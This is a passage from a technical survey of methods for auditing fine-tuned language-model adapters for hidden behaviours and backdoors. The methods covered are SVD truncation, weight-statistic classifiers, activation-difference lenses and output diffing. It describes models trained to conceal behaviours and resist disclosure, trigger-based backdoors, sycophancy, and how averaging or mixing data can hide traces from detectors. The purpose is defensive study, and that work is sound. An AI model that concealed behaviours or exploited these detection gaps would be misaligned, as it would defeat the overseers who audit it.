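A second method, SVD rank truncation, keeps only the largest singular component of the weight difference in each matrix. The operator adds these components to the base model and questions the resulting model. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (Naphade, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method to find behaviours that a model conceals.

Whether one piece can stand in for a whole matrix depends on how the strengths are distributed. The ordinary rank is a poor guide because it counts every piece with a strength above zero, however weak. Stable rank takes the strengths into account. If σ₁ is the largest singular value of a matrix M, then

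stable rank of M = (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …) / σ₁²

The numerator is the sum of the squared entries of M. The stable rank is 1 if there is only one piece, and it equals the ordinary rank if all the pieces are equally strong. Multiplying M by a nonzero constant doesn't change the stable rank.

The earlier example matrix, with singular values 4 and 2, has a stable rank of (16 + 4)/16 = 1.25. Truncating a matrix to rank 1 keeps a share of its squared size equal to one divided by its stable rank, which is 80% in this example. Adding 15 more singular values of 0.1 would raise the ordinary rank from 2 to 17 but the stable rank only to about 1.26.

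A low stable rank therefore means that truncation keeps most of the weight change. This is necessary for the method to work well, but not sufficient. If the behaviour of interest comes from the weaker piece of the example matrix, truncation loses it despite keeping 80% of the change.

The blog post *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* reports that most matrices in one adapter had a stable rank between 1 and 2, so the largest singular component of each held at least half of its squared Frobenius norm. The adapter had learned a hidden behaviour and a reluctance to reveal it. The experimenters hypothesised that the largest components carried the behaviour and the smaller ones carried the reluctance. If so, a model that kept only the largest components would disclose what the full model concealed. They call this speculative, since there is no strong theoretical reason for training to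 separate the two so neatly.

### The AuditBench models

That adapter comes from AuditBench (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a collection of model organisms, which are models that researchers fine-tune to have a known behaviour in order to test detection methods. It includes 56 models built from Llama 3.3 70B, as well as versions based on Qwen 3 14B. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users who are wrong, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic.

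Sheshadri and colleagues instilled each behaviour in two ways, using rank-64 LoRA adapters:

- For the transcript models, the training data were 6,000 conversations. In half of them an assistant displayed the behaviour, and the other half were ordinary conversations that kept the model normal on most inputs.
- For the synthetic-document models, the data were 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which testers had observed the behaviour. The model read descriptions of the behaviour without seeing it demonstrated in conversation.

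All the models then received further training against disclosure, in two versions, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

To compare detection methods, Sheshadri and colleagues used another language model as an investigator. It questioned the target model and then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and a separate model judged whether any was right. With chat access alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts.

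### Results of rank-1 truncation

The truncation experiment used a simpler procedure. The experimenters reduced every adapter matrix to rank 1 and asked each truncated model the same 15 questions, all variations on whether it had any unusual habits. An investigator model read the answers and made ten guesses. The experimenters repeated the experiment nine times.

In one example, the behaviour was praising Anthropic researchers. When prompted to name a habit that it would normally avoid mentioning, the full model gave only hedging too much. The truncated model's answer was that it might be too agreeable towards people with certain professional affiliations, and it included a suggestion to test this by claiming to be an AI researcher. That answer is incomplete, but it would give an investigator a good lead.

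The method succeeded 85% to 98% of the time on synthetic-document models, but only 18% to 38% of the time on transcript models, compared with roughly 40% for ordinary prompting. It also succeeded more often on overt behaviours, such as deferring to users, than on behaviours confined to a particular context, such as planting flaws in reward functions.

The best tool in AuditBench, which had the models continue many varied pieces of raw text, had already reached 83% and 87% on the two groups of synthetic-document models without using any weights. The truncation experiment also used GPT-5 as the investigator instead of Claude Haiku 4.5, which could account for part of the improvement. Naphade and colleagues report that a method based only on the models' outputs did as well as truncation. It compares the next-token probabilities of the fine-tuned model and a reference model, and amplifies the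 differences. So a well-designed comparison of outputs may find nearly everything that the weights could reveal about these behaviours.

*SVD on weight differences for model auditing* gives two possible explanations for the gap between the two kinds of model. The first is that they differ in self-knowledge. Before the training against disclosure, the synthetic-document models confessed their behaviour 59% of the time and the transcript models only 10.5%. At best, truncation undoes the later training, so it will not enable a model to describe behaviour it could not describe before that training.

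The second explanation is that the behaviour and the reluctance to disclose it may be less cleanly separated in the transcript adapters, since the stable ranks of the synthetic-document adapters were more concentrated at the low end. The training data could contribute to this, although the experimenters do not suggest it. Half of the transcript data was ordinary conversations, which may have added other changes, whereas the synthetic documents all concerned the hidden behaviour.

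The right response for an operator depends on which explanation is correct. If the problem is self-knowledge, the largest singular direction may well contain the behaviour, and the operator should test what the truncated model does instead of asking it to report the behaviour. If the problem is geometry, the operator should keep more directions. The experiment can't settle which explanation is correct, because its questions mainly tested whether the model would report the behaviour.

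Either way, the transcript result is probably the better guide to federated fine-tuning, because a client whose users reward agreement trains the model on conversations in which the assistant agrees. The client is unlikely to train the model on documents that describe it as sycophantic.

### When the strongest direction belongs to the majority

Each AuditBench model has one hidden behaviour, while an aggregated update may contain many. The closest available test of a mixed update used a single adapter from Marks and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to exploit 52 known biases in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. One bias was a preference for numbers with a decimal place, as in "15.0 push-ups".

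The stable ranks of this adapter's matrices were much higher than those in AuditBench. The investigator could make only ten guesses, so it could identify at most ten of the 52 biases. It identified none with one piece per matrix, three with two pieces, and three with three pieces. With three pieces, it also worked out that the biases were related to reward models. This was a brief experiment on one adapter, but it suggests that one piece per matrix is not enough when training has taught a model many things.

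Averaging client updates preserves a change that all clients make and shrinks one that only a few make. Clients with different data may still have much in common, such as the format of a chat or the usual length of an answer. The largest singular direction of the averaged update may therefore reflect these shared habits, even if some clients taught the model something worrying. This is an inference from how averaging works, and the published experiments on WeightWatch and truncation did not measure it.

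Suppose ten clients have equal weight. All ten learn the same chat format, as a piece of strength 1. Three also learn to agree with users, as a piece of strength 2 whose input and output directions are at right angles to those of the format piece. Truncating any of these three clients' adapters to rank 1 would keep the agreement piece, since it is stronger. In the exact average, the format piece still has strength 1, but the agreement piece has strength 3 × 2/10 = 0.6. Truncating the average to rank 1 would keep the format piece and remove the agreement piece.

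Stable rank does not reveal this problem. It is (4 + 1)/4 = 1.25 for each of the three clients and (1 + 0.36)/1 = 1.36 for the average. Both values are in the range that looked favourable in AuditBench, but the largest singular direction identifies the right piece only for the individual clients.

The problem disappears if the behaviour is common. If six of the ten clients taught agreement, its strength in the average would be 1.2 and it would rank first. Sycophancy could plausibly be this common, because many clients may train on their users' approval, but behaviour caused by a fault in one client's reward is less likely to be.

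The effect of the shared format also depends on the starting point. A model that already follows the chat format needs little change to keep doing so, so the format component should be weaker if the server starts from a chat model. It should also be weaker in the difference between two late rounds than in the difference from the original base, because the model will have learned the format from the clients early on. The OLMo data support the claim that a subject's share of the training data does not determine its share of the strong directions. But they come from one model's centralized training, so they cannot show which changes would dominate an average over clients.

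This problem affects WeightWatch less than rank-1 truncation because WeightWatch monitors 20 directions per matrix. In the example, it would monitor both the format and the agreement. But in a stacked update of rank 800, a behaviour from a few clients could fall outside the top 20. Even within the top 20, a weaker direction adds less to the activations, so their similarity to it might stay within the normal range.

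An operator could also keep only the second piece of the update, then only the third, and question each resulting model. However, the pieces are ranked separately in each matrix. The second piece may belong to the agreement in one layer and to the format in the next, so a model built from all the second pieces could contain only parts of each behaviour. A direct test would average an AuditBench adapter with nine adapters trained on ordinary conversations, then check which pieces still make the model reveal its behaviour.

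## Classifying adapters from weight statistics alone

An operator who already knows which fault to look for can train a classifier on adapters whose behaviour is known, instead of interpreting singular directions. The classifier then labels new adapters from their weights, without running the model. Most work on this approach concerns public repositories, where anyone can upload an adapter and users cannot easily tell whether it contains a backdoor.

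### Five statistics for each matrix

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, reduce an adapter to 20 numbers. They take the weight differences of the query, key, value and output matrices in one attention layer and compute five statistics for each:

- The largest singular value, σ₁, is the strength of the strongest piece.
- The Frobenius norm, √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …), measures the overall size of the change.
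- The energy concentration, σ₁/(σ₁ + σ₂ + …), is the strongest piece's share of the total strength.
- The spectral entropy is −Σ πⱼ ln πⱼ, where πⱼ is piece j's share of the total strength. It is zero if there is only one piece and reaches its maximum, ln r, if all r pieces are equally strong.
- The kurtosis describes the matrix's individual entries. It is the average fourth power of their deviations from the mean, divided by the square of their variance. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and a few unusually large entries push the value higher.

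For the earlier matrix with singular values 4 and 2, the largest singular value is 4, the Frobenius norm is √20 ≈ 4.47, and the energy concentration is 4/6 ≈ 0.67. The strongest piece accounted for 80% of the change under the earlier measure because that measure squares the singular values. The spectral entropy is −(⅔ ln ⅔ + ⅓ ln ⅓) ≈ 0.64, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two pieces.

A backdoor is often a simple rule that links a trigger to a response, so Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expected it to produce a few dominant components, with high concentration and low entropy.

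### Accuracy on new adapters

They tested this on three small language models, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Gemma 2 2B. For each model they used 400 harmless adapters, trained on eight datasets that included general instructions, school mathematics and code, and 100 adapters with backdoors. The backdoor trigger was either the rare string "cf" or the phrase "Important update:", and it appeared in 1%, 3% or 5% of the training examples. Each model had its own logistic regression classifier, which gives each statistic a learned weight and converts the weighted sum into a score between 0 and 1.

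The classifiers made no mistakes on 100 new adapters per model, half of which had backdoors. Because each test included only 50 harmless adapters, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%.

The new adapters came from separate training runs, but they used the same two triggers, the same poisoning rates and four of the same eight datasets. The experiment did not test a classifier on an unfamiliar trigger or on another model. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also did not find a backdoor pattern common to all three models, so screening adapters for a fourth model requires a new labelled collection. *PEFTGuard* (2024), an earlier classifier that reads the adapter's parameters directly, reports success on ranks and attacks that were absent from its training data. Transfer to unfamiliar attacks therefore seems possible, but that result does not show that classifiers using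 the 20 statistics can do it.

The training tasks may also have contributed to the perfect score. The description of the collection lists the harmless adapters' datasets, but for the backdoored adapters it gives only the triggers and poisoning rates. If the two groups had different mixtures of tasks, a classifier could partly have learned to recognise the tasks.

To see which statistics mattered, the experimenters ranked the adapters by each one alone and calculated its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen backdoored adapter above a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5. They allowed the ranking to run in either direction and averaged over the four matrices.

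| Statistic | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Frobenius norm | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Energy concentration | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Spectral entropy | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Kurtosis | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

The two measures of size were the weakest on every model. How well the two groups separated also depended on the layer. On a combined measure of separation from 0 to 1, adapters in layer 21 scored 0.79 and those in layer 9 scored 0.07. Changing the rank between 8 and 32 had a smaller effect.

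The experimenters also recovered some of the content of a backdoor whose response was "HACKED". In the Llama adapters, they listed the 20 tokens that the output matrix's strongest output direction promoted most. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the first token related to "HACKED" ranked about fifth on average, but at 1% the list usually contained no such token.

### Whether the norm reflects behaviour or training

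The Frobenius norm did much better in another study of backdoors. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained adapters for Qwen 2.5 1.5B to label prompts as harmless or as prompt injections, which are attempts to override a model's instructions. The backdoor made the model label any prompt containing the trigger as harmless.

Each adapter changed 196 matrices. Lelle divided the norm of each change by the square root of the matrix's number of entries, then calculated the standard deviation of the results across the 196 matrices. All 30 adapters with backdoors had a higher standard deviation than all four clean ones, which gives an AUC of 1. Measures of how much the largest singular values dominated were little better than chance, with AUCs between 0.52 and 0.64.

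The studies may disagree about the norm for two reasons. Lelle's backdoors enlarged the feed-forward matrices by about 2% to 3% but the attention matrices by only 0.4% to 1.4%, and Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues examined only attention matrices. Their harmless adapters also came from eight datasets, while Lelle's all came from one, and differences between tasks could easily hide a shift of a few percent.

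In Lelle's main comparison, all the adapters had the same rank and learning rate and trained for 200 steps, so differences in these settings did not cause the higher values. The separation also held across several random seeds, which set the adapter's initial values and the order of the data. But Lelle did not include harmless examples that taught an equally unusual exception. Such an exception might also enlarge the weight change, in which case the statistic would detect additional learning of any kind.

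The results were less consistent when the model or the training setup changed:

- At rank 8, the threshold from rank 16 missed every backdoor, and at rank 32 it flagged every adapter, including the clean ones. Going from rank 8 to rank 16 raised the clean adapters' values by roughly 30%, compared with about 4% for adding a backdoor at rank 16. New thresholds for each rank restored perfect separation, though on only six adapters per rank.
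- On the larger Qwen 2.5 7B, the AUC fell to about 0.65. The random seed affected the statistic more than the number of poisoned examples did. The best of the 19 statistics that Lelle tried caught 9 of 19 backdoors without false alarms.
- On Llama 3.2 1B, the standard deviation no longer separated the two groups, but four other statistics did. Three were average norms, taken over all the matrices, the feed-forward matrices and the attention matrices, and the fourth compared the norms of B and A. This comparison had only three adapters on each side, so a useless statistic would rank all three backdoors highest one time in 20. The three averages also overlap, so they are not independent confirmations.

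Lelle also tested how the models answered prompts that began with possible triggers. This test used the same threshold for all three models and caught the backdoors it was tried on, as long as some of the prompts resembled the real trigger.

The size of the training set also affects the norm. *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (2024) found that adapters trained on fewer examples had larger norms and singular values, and used this to estimate how many examples an adapter was trained on. A benign federated client with little data could therefore be mistaken for a malicious one. The norm can reveal a backdoor when the rest of the training is held constant, but clients usually differ in how much data they have and how long they train.

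### Reading the directions as well as the strengths

The first four statistics discard the singular directions, which describe what an adapter responds to and what it adds. A classifier could take the B and A matrices as input directly, but many different pairs of B and A can produce the same update, so the classifier might treat identical updates as different.

Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, remove this ambiguity before classification. Like Rane, they use QR decomposition to split B into Q_B R_B and Aᵀ into Q_A R_A, then apply singular value decomposition to the small matrix R_B R_Aᵀ. Besides the singular values, this gives short output and input direction vectors. Multiplying these by Q_B and Q_A, respectively, gives the singular directions of the full update.

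Any two pairs of factors with the same product now give the same pieces, apart from two ambiguities. Reversing the signs of both directions in a piece leaves the piece unchanged, so W2T applies a fixed sign convention. If two pieces are equally strong, as in half the identity matrix, their directions are not unique.

A neural network then converts each piece into a vector, combines the vectors within each matrix, and combines the matrices into one description of the adapter. Han and colleagues trained classifiers on three collections to identify attributes of the adapters' training data:

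- Each of 10,177 image-generator adapters had learned one person's face, and the classifier predicted 40 attributes such as grey hair. The AUC was 0.90.
- Each of 11,788 image-generator adapters had learned one photograph of a bird, and the classifier predicted 312 attributes. The AUC was 0.74.
- Each of 20,000 adapters for Llama 3.2 3B had learned one short text, and the classifier predicted which of 28 emotions it expressed. The AUC was 0.61.

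The same network did much worse when given the raw factors of the face adapters, with results close to those of ordinary networks that read B and A directly. GLNet, a rival method that handles the ambiguity inside the classifier, did almost as well as W2T on faces but no better than guessing on emotions. The language result is the most relevant to federated fine-tuning and also the weakest, although an adapter trained on one short text may contain little for a classifier to detect.

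W2T was much better at predicting performance. Han and colleagues trained 10,000 adapters for Llama 3.2 3B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and predicted each adapter's accuracy from its weights. The average error was 0.32 percentage points, and the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was 0.95.

However, these adapters were all trained on the same dataset. They differed in settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, which affect both accuracy and the norm of the weight change. W2T may therefore have learned to recognise the training settings. Predicting accuracy from the norm alone would have been a useful control, but Han and colleagues compared W2T only with other networks that take the weights as input. The attribute results are better evidence that weights reveal content, because the labels came from the training data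 while the settings varied.

Han and colleagues also used the performance predictor, without further training, to search a mixed collection for adapters trained on the same task as a given example. On a scale where 100 means the ten closest matches were all correct, W2T averaged 66, while directly comparing the raw weights averaged 36. W2T scored 99 for another set of science questions but only 25 for school mathematics. An operator could in principle look for sycophantic adapters by training one and searching for similar updates, but these uneven results suggest that similarity is an unreliable guide.

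### Labels, categories and rank

All these classifiers need labelled examples. To detect sycophancy, an operator would have to train many sycophantic adapters and many comparable ones without the behaviour, using the same base model and similar training settings. A classifier trained on backdoored adapters is a poor substitute, because a sycophantic model may agree with users on many ordinary subjects, and there is no clear reason why such a broad change should leave the same concentrated pattern in the weights as a rule about one trigger.

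A positive result also gives only a category, such as "backdoor" or "sycophantic". The operator would still have to question the model to find out what triggers the backdoor, or which users or subjects the sycophancy affects.

Adapters are also harder to classify when their ranks differ. Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Adapters as Data*, point out that a fixed-size representation cannot hold adapters of different ranks, and they use padding to fit ranks 1 and 2 into one system. In FLoRA, the maximum spectral entropy would rise from ln 16 ≈ 2.77 for one client at rank 16 to ln 800 ≈ 6.68 for 50 clients, so a threshold learned from single adapters would not work for the aggregate.

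### How averaging would change the statistics

The backdoor studies classified single adapters, and Han and colleagues say that W2T does not yet cover merged or composed ones. The effects of averaging described here are therefore inferences from the formulas. Suppose that two clients have equal weight, that each has an update with singular values 4 and 2, and that the server uses exact averaging. The result depends on how the clients' directions are related:

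| Statistic | Either client | Average, all directions unrelated | Average, same strongest piece and opposite weaker pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Frobenius norm | 4.47 | 3.16 | 4 |
| Energy concentration | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Spectral entropy | 0.64 | 1.33 | 0 |

If the directions are orthogonal, the average has four components, with strengths 2, 2, 1 and 1. It is smaller and more evenly spread than either client's update, so a detector of concentrated changes would be less likely to flag it, even if both clients had backdoors.

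A harmless average can also look like a backdoored one. If both clients learned the same chat format and their other changes cancelled out, only the format would remain. The average would then have the highest possible concentration and zero entropy, which resembles the pattern expected of a backdoor.

Averaging the clients' adapter entries would usually move their kurtosis towards 3, because averages of many independent numbers tend towards a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. If ten clients' entries were independent with equal variance and every client had a kurtosis of 8, the average would have a kurtosis of 3.5. If one client had a kurtosis of 8 and the others had 3, the average would have a kurtosis of 3.05. The change would probably be smaller for real clients, because they start from the same model and learn some of the same things, so their entries are not fully independent.

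The norm would also depend on the number of clients. If ten clients had equally large but unrelated updates, the norm of the average would be about 32% of one client's norm. Lelle's backdoors changed the statistic by about 4%, so a small difference in the number of clients could have a larger effect than a backdoor.

An operator could train the classifier on averages instead of single adapters. The operator would train labelled adapters, combine them using the real system's aggregation scheme and number of clients, and vary how many had the behaviour. The simulated clients would also need realistic differences in data and training time, which the operator may not know. If the server receives each client's adapter separately, it can classify the adapters before averaging them, as Safe-FedLLM does.

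## The Activation Difference Lens and the choice of probe inputs

A classifier of weight statistics needs labelled adapters. Comparing activations needs no labels, but the server has to choose probe inputs without having any of the clients' texts. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that lacking these texts matters less if the fine-tuning was narrow, meaning that it covered a single subject or task. They could often tell what a model had learned by comparing activations on the first few words of random web pages.

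### How the method works

The Activation Difference Lens (ADL) has four steps:

1. Run 10,000 web texts through the base model and the fine-tuned model. In the middle layer, compute the activation difference at each of the first five tokens and average it over all the texts. This gives five vectors, one for each position.
2. Translate each vector into tokens with two tools, the logit lens and Patchscope.
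3. Steer the fine-tuned model: multiply a vector by a constant and add it to the activations at every token while the model answers 20 ordinary requests, such as one for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.
4. Give the token lists and the steered answers to an investigating agent, in most of the experiments GPT-5, and ask it what the fine-tuning was for.

A language model's last step converts the final layer's activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies this step to a vector from an earlier layer and skips the layers in between, so it assumes that the earlier layer represents words in the same way as the final one. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) drops this assumption in a variant called ADL-J, which first multiplies the vector by a matrix that estimates how a shift in the earlier layer would change the final layer.

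Patchscope uses the model's own later layers to translate the difference vector into words. The experimenter writes a prompt that repeats unrelated words ("man → man", "1135 → 1135", "hello → hello") and ends with a question mark, a pattern that makes the model likely to repeat whatever comes next. The experimenter then replaces the middle-layer activations at the question mark with the difference vector, and the model's predictions for the next token show which words the vector resembles. Minder and colleagues used three such prompts and kept only the tokens that ranked highly for all three. They also rescaled the vector to the usual length of an activation, tried 30 multiples of it, and had another language model pick the most coherent list of tokens.

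For a model trained on risky financial advice, the token list included "stocks", "investments" and "high". When steered, the same model answered the request for a joke with "Triple the risk to make returns?" The tokens reveal the subject of the training, and the steered answer also reveals the attitude. Steering may therefore be more useful than the token list for sycophancy, which has no characteristic vocabulary.

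A network trained to describe activations in sentences might also express more than a list of tokens can. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests such a network on activation differences. The network was trained on one model's ordinary activations, so the test applies it both to a different model and to a new kind of input, the difference between activation vectors.

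### Results on 33 model organisms

Minder and colleagues tested ADL on 33 model organisms built from seven language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Most of the organisms were trained with LoRA. In their tests, full fine-tuning left slightly stronger traces.

- Twenty had learned a false fact from invented documents, such as wrong advice on baking cakes.
- Six had learned to give bad advice about medicine, extreme sports or finance, which also made them misbehave on other subjects.
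- Six played a guessing game in which they had to hide a word and give hints.
- One had trained on sequences of numbers that gave it a fondness for cats. Its Patchscope list included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

Another language model graded each agent's conclusions from 1 to 5. The chat-only agents received the models' ordinary answers to the same 20 requests. Some agents could also send their own prompts to both the base and fine-tuned models.

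| Agent | Prompts it could send | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ADL results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With ADL results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

(One model out of 33 would be 3%, so the figure of 1% may count individual runs. Each agent ran five times.)

A grade of 2 was easy to reach, since the agent only had to name the rough topic of a false fact or, for bad advice, either name the topic or notice that the model gave advice in an unusual way. From the ADL results alone, the agent detected harmful training or abnormal behaviour in three of the six bad-advice models. ADL is therefore better at revealing the topic of a model's training than the behaviour the model learned, though an operator worried about sycophancy mainly needs to know the behaviour.

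Minder and colleagues also compared some fine-tuned chat models with the original pretrained model, so the difference included all of the chat training. The trace was weaker, but the agent did about as well. A server that keeps the original base as its reference may therefore still detect a strong recent change.

### Why unrelated text is enough

The documents in a narrow training set all share some content. A model trained only on documents about baking can improve its predictions by always shifting its activations towards baking, and nothing in the training data penalises it for doing so on other subjects. Minder and colleagues regard this constant bias as a form of overfitting.

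Averaging isolates the constant part. The activation difference on a text x can be written as

δ(x) = c + s(x)

where c is the constant bias and s(x) is the part that varies from text to text and averages to zero. Over 10,000 independent texts, the average of s(x) is typically about a hundredth of its usual size, since √10,000 = 100, so c is nearly all that remains.

To test whether the bias helped with the training data, the experimenters removed it while the model ran, replacing the part of the fine-tuned activations along the bias direction with the corresponding part of the base activations. For example, if the bias pointed along the first coordinate, fine-tuned activations of (4, 3) and base activations of (1, 2) would give (1, 3). The replacement made predictions worse on the fine-tuning documents in all three models tested. On ordinary web text, it improved predictions in the Qwen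 and Llama models. It made them slightly worse in the Gemma model, but so did replacing other directions, so that result is weak evidence about the bias itself.

### Mixing in unrelated data

If the bias comes from narrow data, broader data should weaken it. Minder and colleagues tested this by adding increasing amounts of web text to a training set of 40,000 documents about a false fact. They did this for three false facts in each of three small models.

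| Ratio of false-fact documents to web texts | Web texts added | Traces found by ADL |
|---|---|---|
| 1:0 | 0 | Clear in all three models |
| 1:0.1 | 4,000 | Much weaker; gone in Llama 3.2 1B |
| 1:1 | 40,000 | No agent averaged a grade above 2 |
| 1:2 | 80,000 | Steered answers close to those of an unsteered model; a few relevant tokens left in Qwen3 1.7B |

In Llama, measured belief in the false facts fell along with the trace, so part of the lost signal was due to weaker learning. In Qwen and Gemma, belief fell much less. These models had learned nearly the same thing as before, but ADL no longer revealed it.

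A similar experiment mixed ordinary conversations into the training data of the bad-advice models. The traces weakened, but the agent using them still did better than the best chat-only agent. The models remained misaligned. Their rate of misaligned answers depended much more on whether the training advice covered finance, sports or medicine than on whether the data were mixed, so a weak trace is poor evidence that a model is safe.

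ADL revealed even less about broad fine-tuning. When Minder and colleagues compared three pretrained models with their chat versions, they found no clear trace of the chat training. In three models adapted to interpret food, biomedical or remote-sensing images, the traces were faint but sometimes enough for the agent to describe the training. Minder and colleagues warn that narrowly trained model organisms may be unrealistically easy to interpret. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) makes the related claim that how interpretable a model organism is depends strongly on how researchers train it.

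### Why averaging weights is different from mixing data

The mixing results suggest that ADL would find little in an update averaged over varied clients, because such an update covers many subjects. But those results may not apply here, because Minder and colleagues mixed data rather than averaging weights, and the two affect a constant bias differently.

In mixed training, a single model trains on both baking documents and web pages. A constant shift towards baking improves its predictions on the baking documents but worsens them on the web pages, so training pushes the model to make the shift only where it helps. A federated client trains only on its own data. If those data are narrow, training does not penalize the constant bias, and the client's update contains it at full strength. Averaging shrinks the bias along with the rest of the update but does not remove it.

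For small updates, the activation difference of the exact average is roughly the average of the clients' activation differences. If only one client in ten changed the model, its bias would be a tenth as strong in the average, but Patchscope rescales the vector before decoding it, so the list of tokens would be almost the same. ADL could therefore reveal what the client had taught the model even if the shared model no longer showed the behaviour.

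One client's bias would be harder to detect if the other nine clients had also changed the model. Suppose each of the ten clients has a bias of strength 1, at right angles to the others. Averaging reduces each bias to 0.1, and together they form a vector of length √10 × 0.1 ≈ 0.32. Each bias is then about a third as long as the combined vector, or a tenth as long with 100 clients. If the ten clients also share a bias of strength 1, for instance towards a chat format, each client's own bias is less than a tenth as long as the combined vector. Other clients' biases are therefore a greater problem for ADL than shrinkage alone.

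The length of local training matters too. If all clients start from the same B and A and take one step of plain gradient descent, averaging their factors with equal weights gives exactly the step that one model would take on all their data mixed together, with each client weighted equally. With ten clients, each client's data is mixed with the others' at a ratio of 1:9, well beyond the 1:2 at which the traces had nearly disappeared, although the other clients' data may also be narrow. With longer local training, each update should keep more of its client's bias. Later rounds may still reduce that bias, because other clients start from the averaged model and train against any bias that raises their loss. These are inferences from how the two procedures work and need testing on real adapters.

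### Comparing next-token scores

Mixing training data may obscure the effects of fine-tuning less in the output scores than in the middle layer's activations. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) runs web texts through both models and subtracts the base model's score for each possible next token from the fine-tuned model's. It records the tokens whose scores rose most at each position, typically the top 100, and finds which appear most often. On the same kind of mixed training sets, this method found more relevant tokens than ADL at every ratio from 1:0 to 1:2, and an agent given its tokens also scored higher.

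One reason may be that an unlikely token can rise consistently without appearing in an answer. Counting detects this, whereas ADL needs a strong average direction.

Kocher and colleagues also tried to separate several subjects in one model. They arranged the score changes in a table with a row for each position in a text and a column for each token, then used non-negative matrix factorisation to group tokens whose scores rose at the same positions. The model had been trained on false facts about baking and about comments in computer code. One group consisted of baking words in English and Chinese, and another mostly of programming words. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from the headings of the training documents, and all three groups included the word "Cake".

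This test with two subjects is closer to an aggregated update than a test with one. However, it used a single model trained on both subjects together, and a real system may have dozens of clients.

### Random web text

Random web text works well for changes that affect nearly every input, but it is much less suitable for changes that depend on the input. If one text in 1,000 concerns medicine, and medical texts produce a shift ten times as large as the constant bias, that shift adds only 1% of the bias's strength to the average.

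ADL is also limited by its use of only the first five tokens. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations at the fifth token cannot depend on anything later. Describing a business plan and asking for an opinion takes far more than five tokens, so ADL would miss sycophancy that appears only after such a description. Averaging over longer texts would not solve this if few of them contained a similar request. Crosscoders, which learn separate features from many individual activations, avoid the averaging but still need texts that activate the change.

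Different texts can reveal different things about the same model. Kocher and colleagues applied their method to a copy of the model with 52 biases about reward models, on which truncation to a few singular directions had failed. With web text, they found tokens related to at least a third of the biases, including "chocolate" for a habit of adding chocolate to recipes. With Spanish or multilingual text, they also found colour words, which corresponded to a bias about answers in Spanish. School mathematics problems revealed a bias towards writing probabilities as odds.

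The experimenters already had a list of the biases and matched these tokens to it. An operator without the list would see "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language, and would have to find out what the model did with them. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the method suggests useful subjects to test than that it identifies a third of the biases by itself.

### Public chat logs

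Logs of real conversations better reflect how people use a shared model, and the operator can use them to compare complete answers. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of user-chatbot conversations, to compare two ways of finding patterns in the answers.

In the simpler method, a language model lists the differences between the two answers to each prompt. A program groups similar differences, and a language model summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as that one model gives more harmful advice. The other method uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A third model processes both sets of answers, and the autoencoder shows which features are more common in one set. Both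 methods use only the written answers, so the experiment does not compare outputs with the fine-tuned model's internals.

Kempf and colleagues tested the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. They defined a hypothesis's frequency as the share of prompts on which the behaviour appeared, and its accuracy as the share of those cases in which it identified the right model. The two methods scored about the same on both measures. The simpler method produced more general descriptions, which are usually easier to act on. For two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, it found that one used more tables, while the autoencoder method found more vertical bars and hyphens.

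For a model trained on risky financial advice, both methods found that it encouraged harmful actions. The simpler method's hypothesis had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4%, or 17 of the 500 prompts. It also found that the model's answers had shortened from an average of 496 tokens to 68. So a simple comparison of answers can find a serious fault without access to the weights, if enough of the prompts trigger it.

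A second model was trained to assume that its user was a woman, and neither method found this behaviour. Few of the WildChat prompts were likely to elicit the assumption, and even those rarely did. Kempf and colleagues suggest that access to the model's internals might have revealed it, but they did not test this.

The same problem would arise with a client's specialised field. If one conversation in 1,000 concerns that field, a random sample of 1,000 prompts has a 37% chance of containing no prompts about it. Even a single example may be too little for a method that looks for recurring differences. Chat logs are therefore suited to finding broad changes, such as sycophancy towards users in general, but can easily miss sycophancy towards one profession or a response to a rare trigger.

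Kempf and colleagues did not compare their methods with ADL. ADL outperformed chat-only agents, but those agents were a weaker form of output comparison, since they saw 20 ordinary answers and could send at most 50 prompts. It is therefore unclear how much ADL adds to a systematic comparison of answers.

### Prompts written for a suspected behaviour

An operator who suspects a particular fault can write prompts that might elicit it, such as questions that include a wrong opinion or programming tasks with tests that are easy to cheat. The operator can then compare the answers, or measure how far the activations move along a direction known to correspond to the behaviour.

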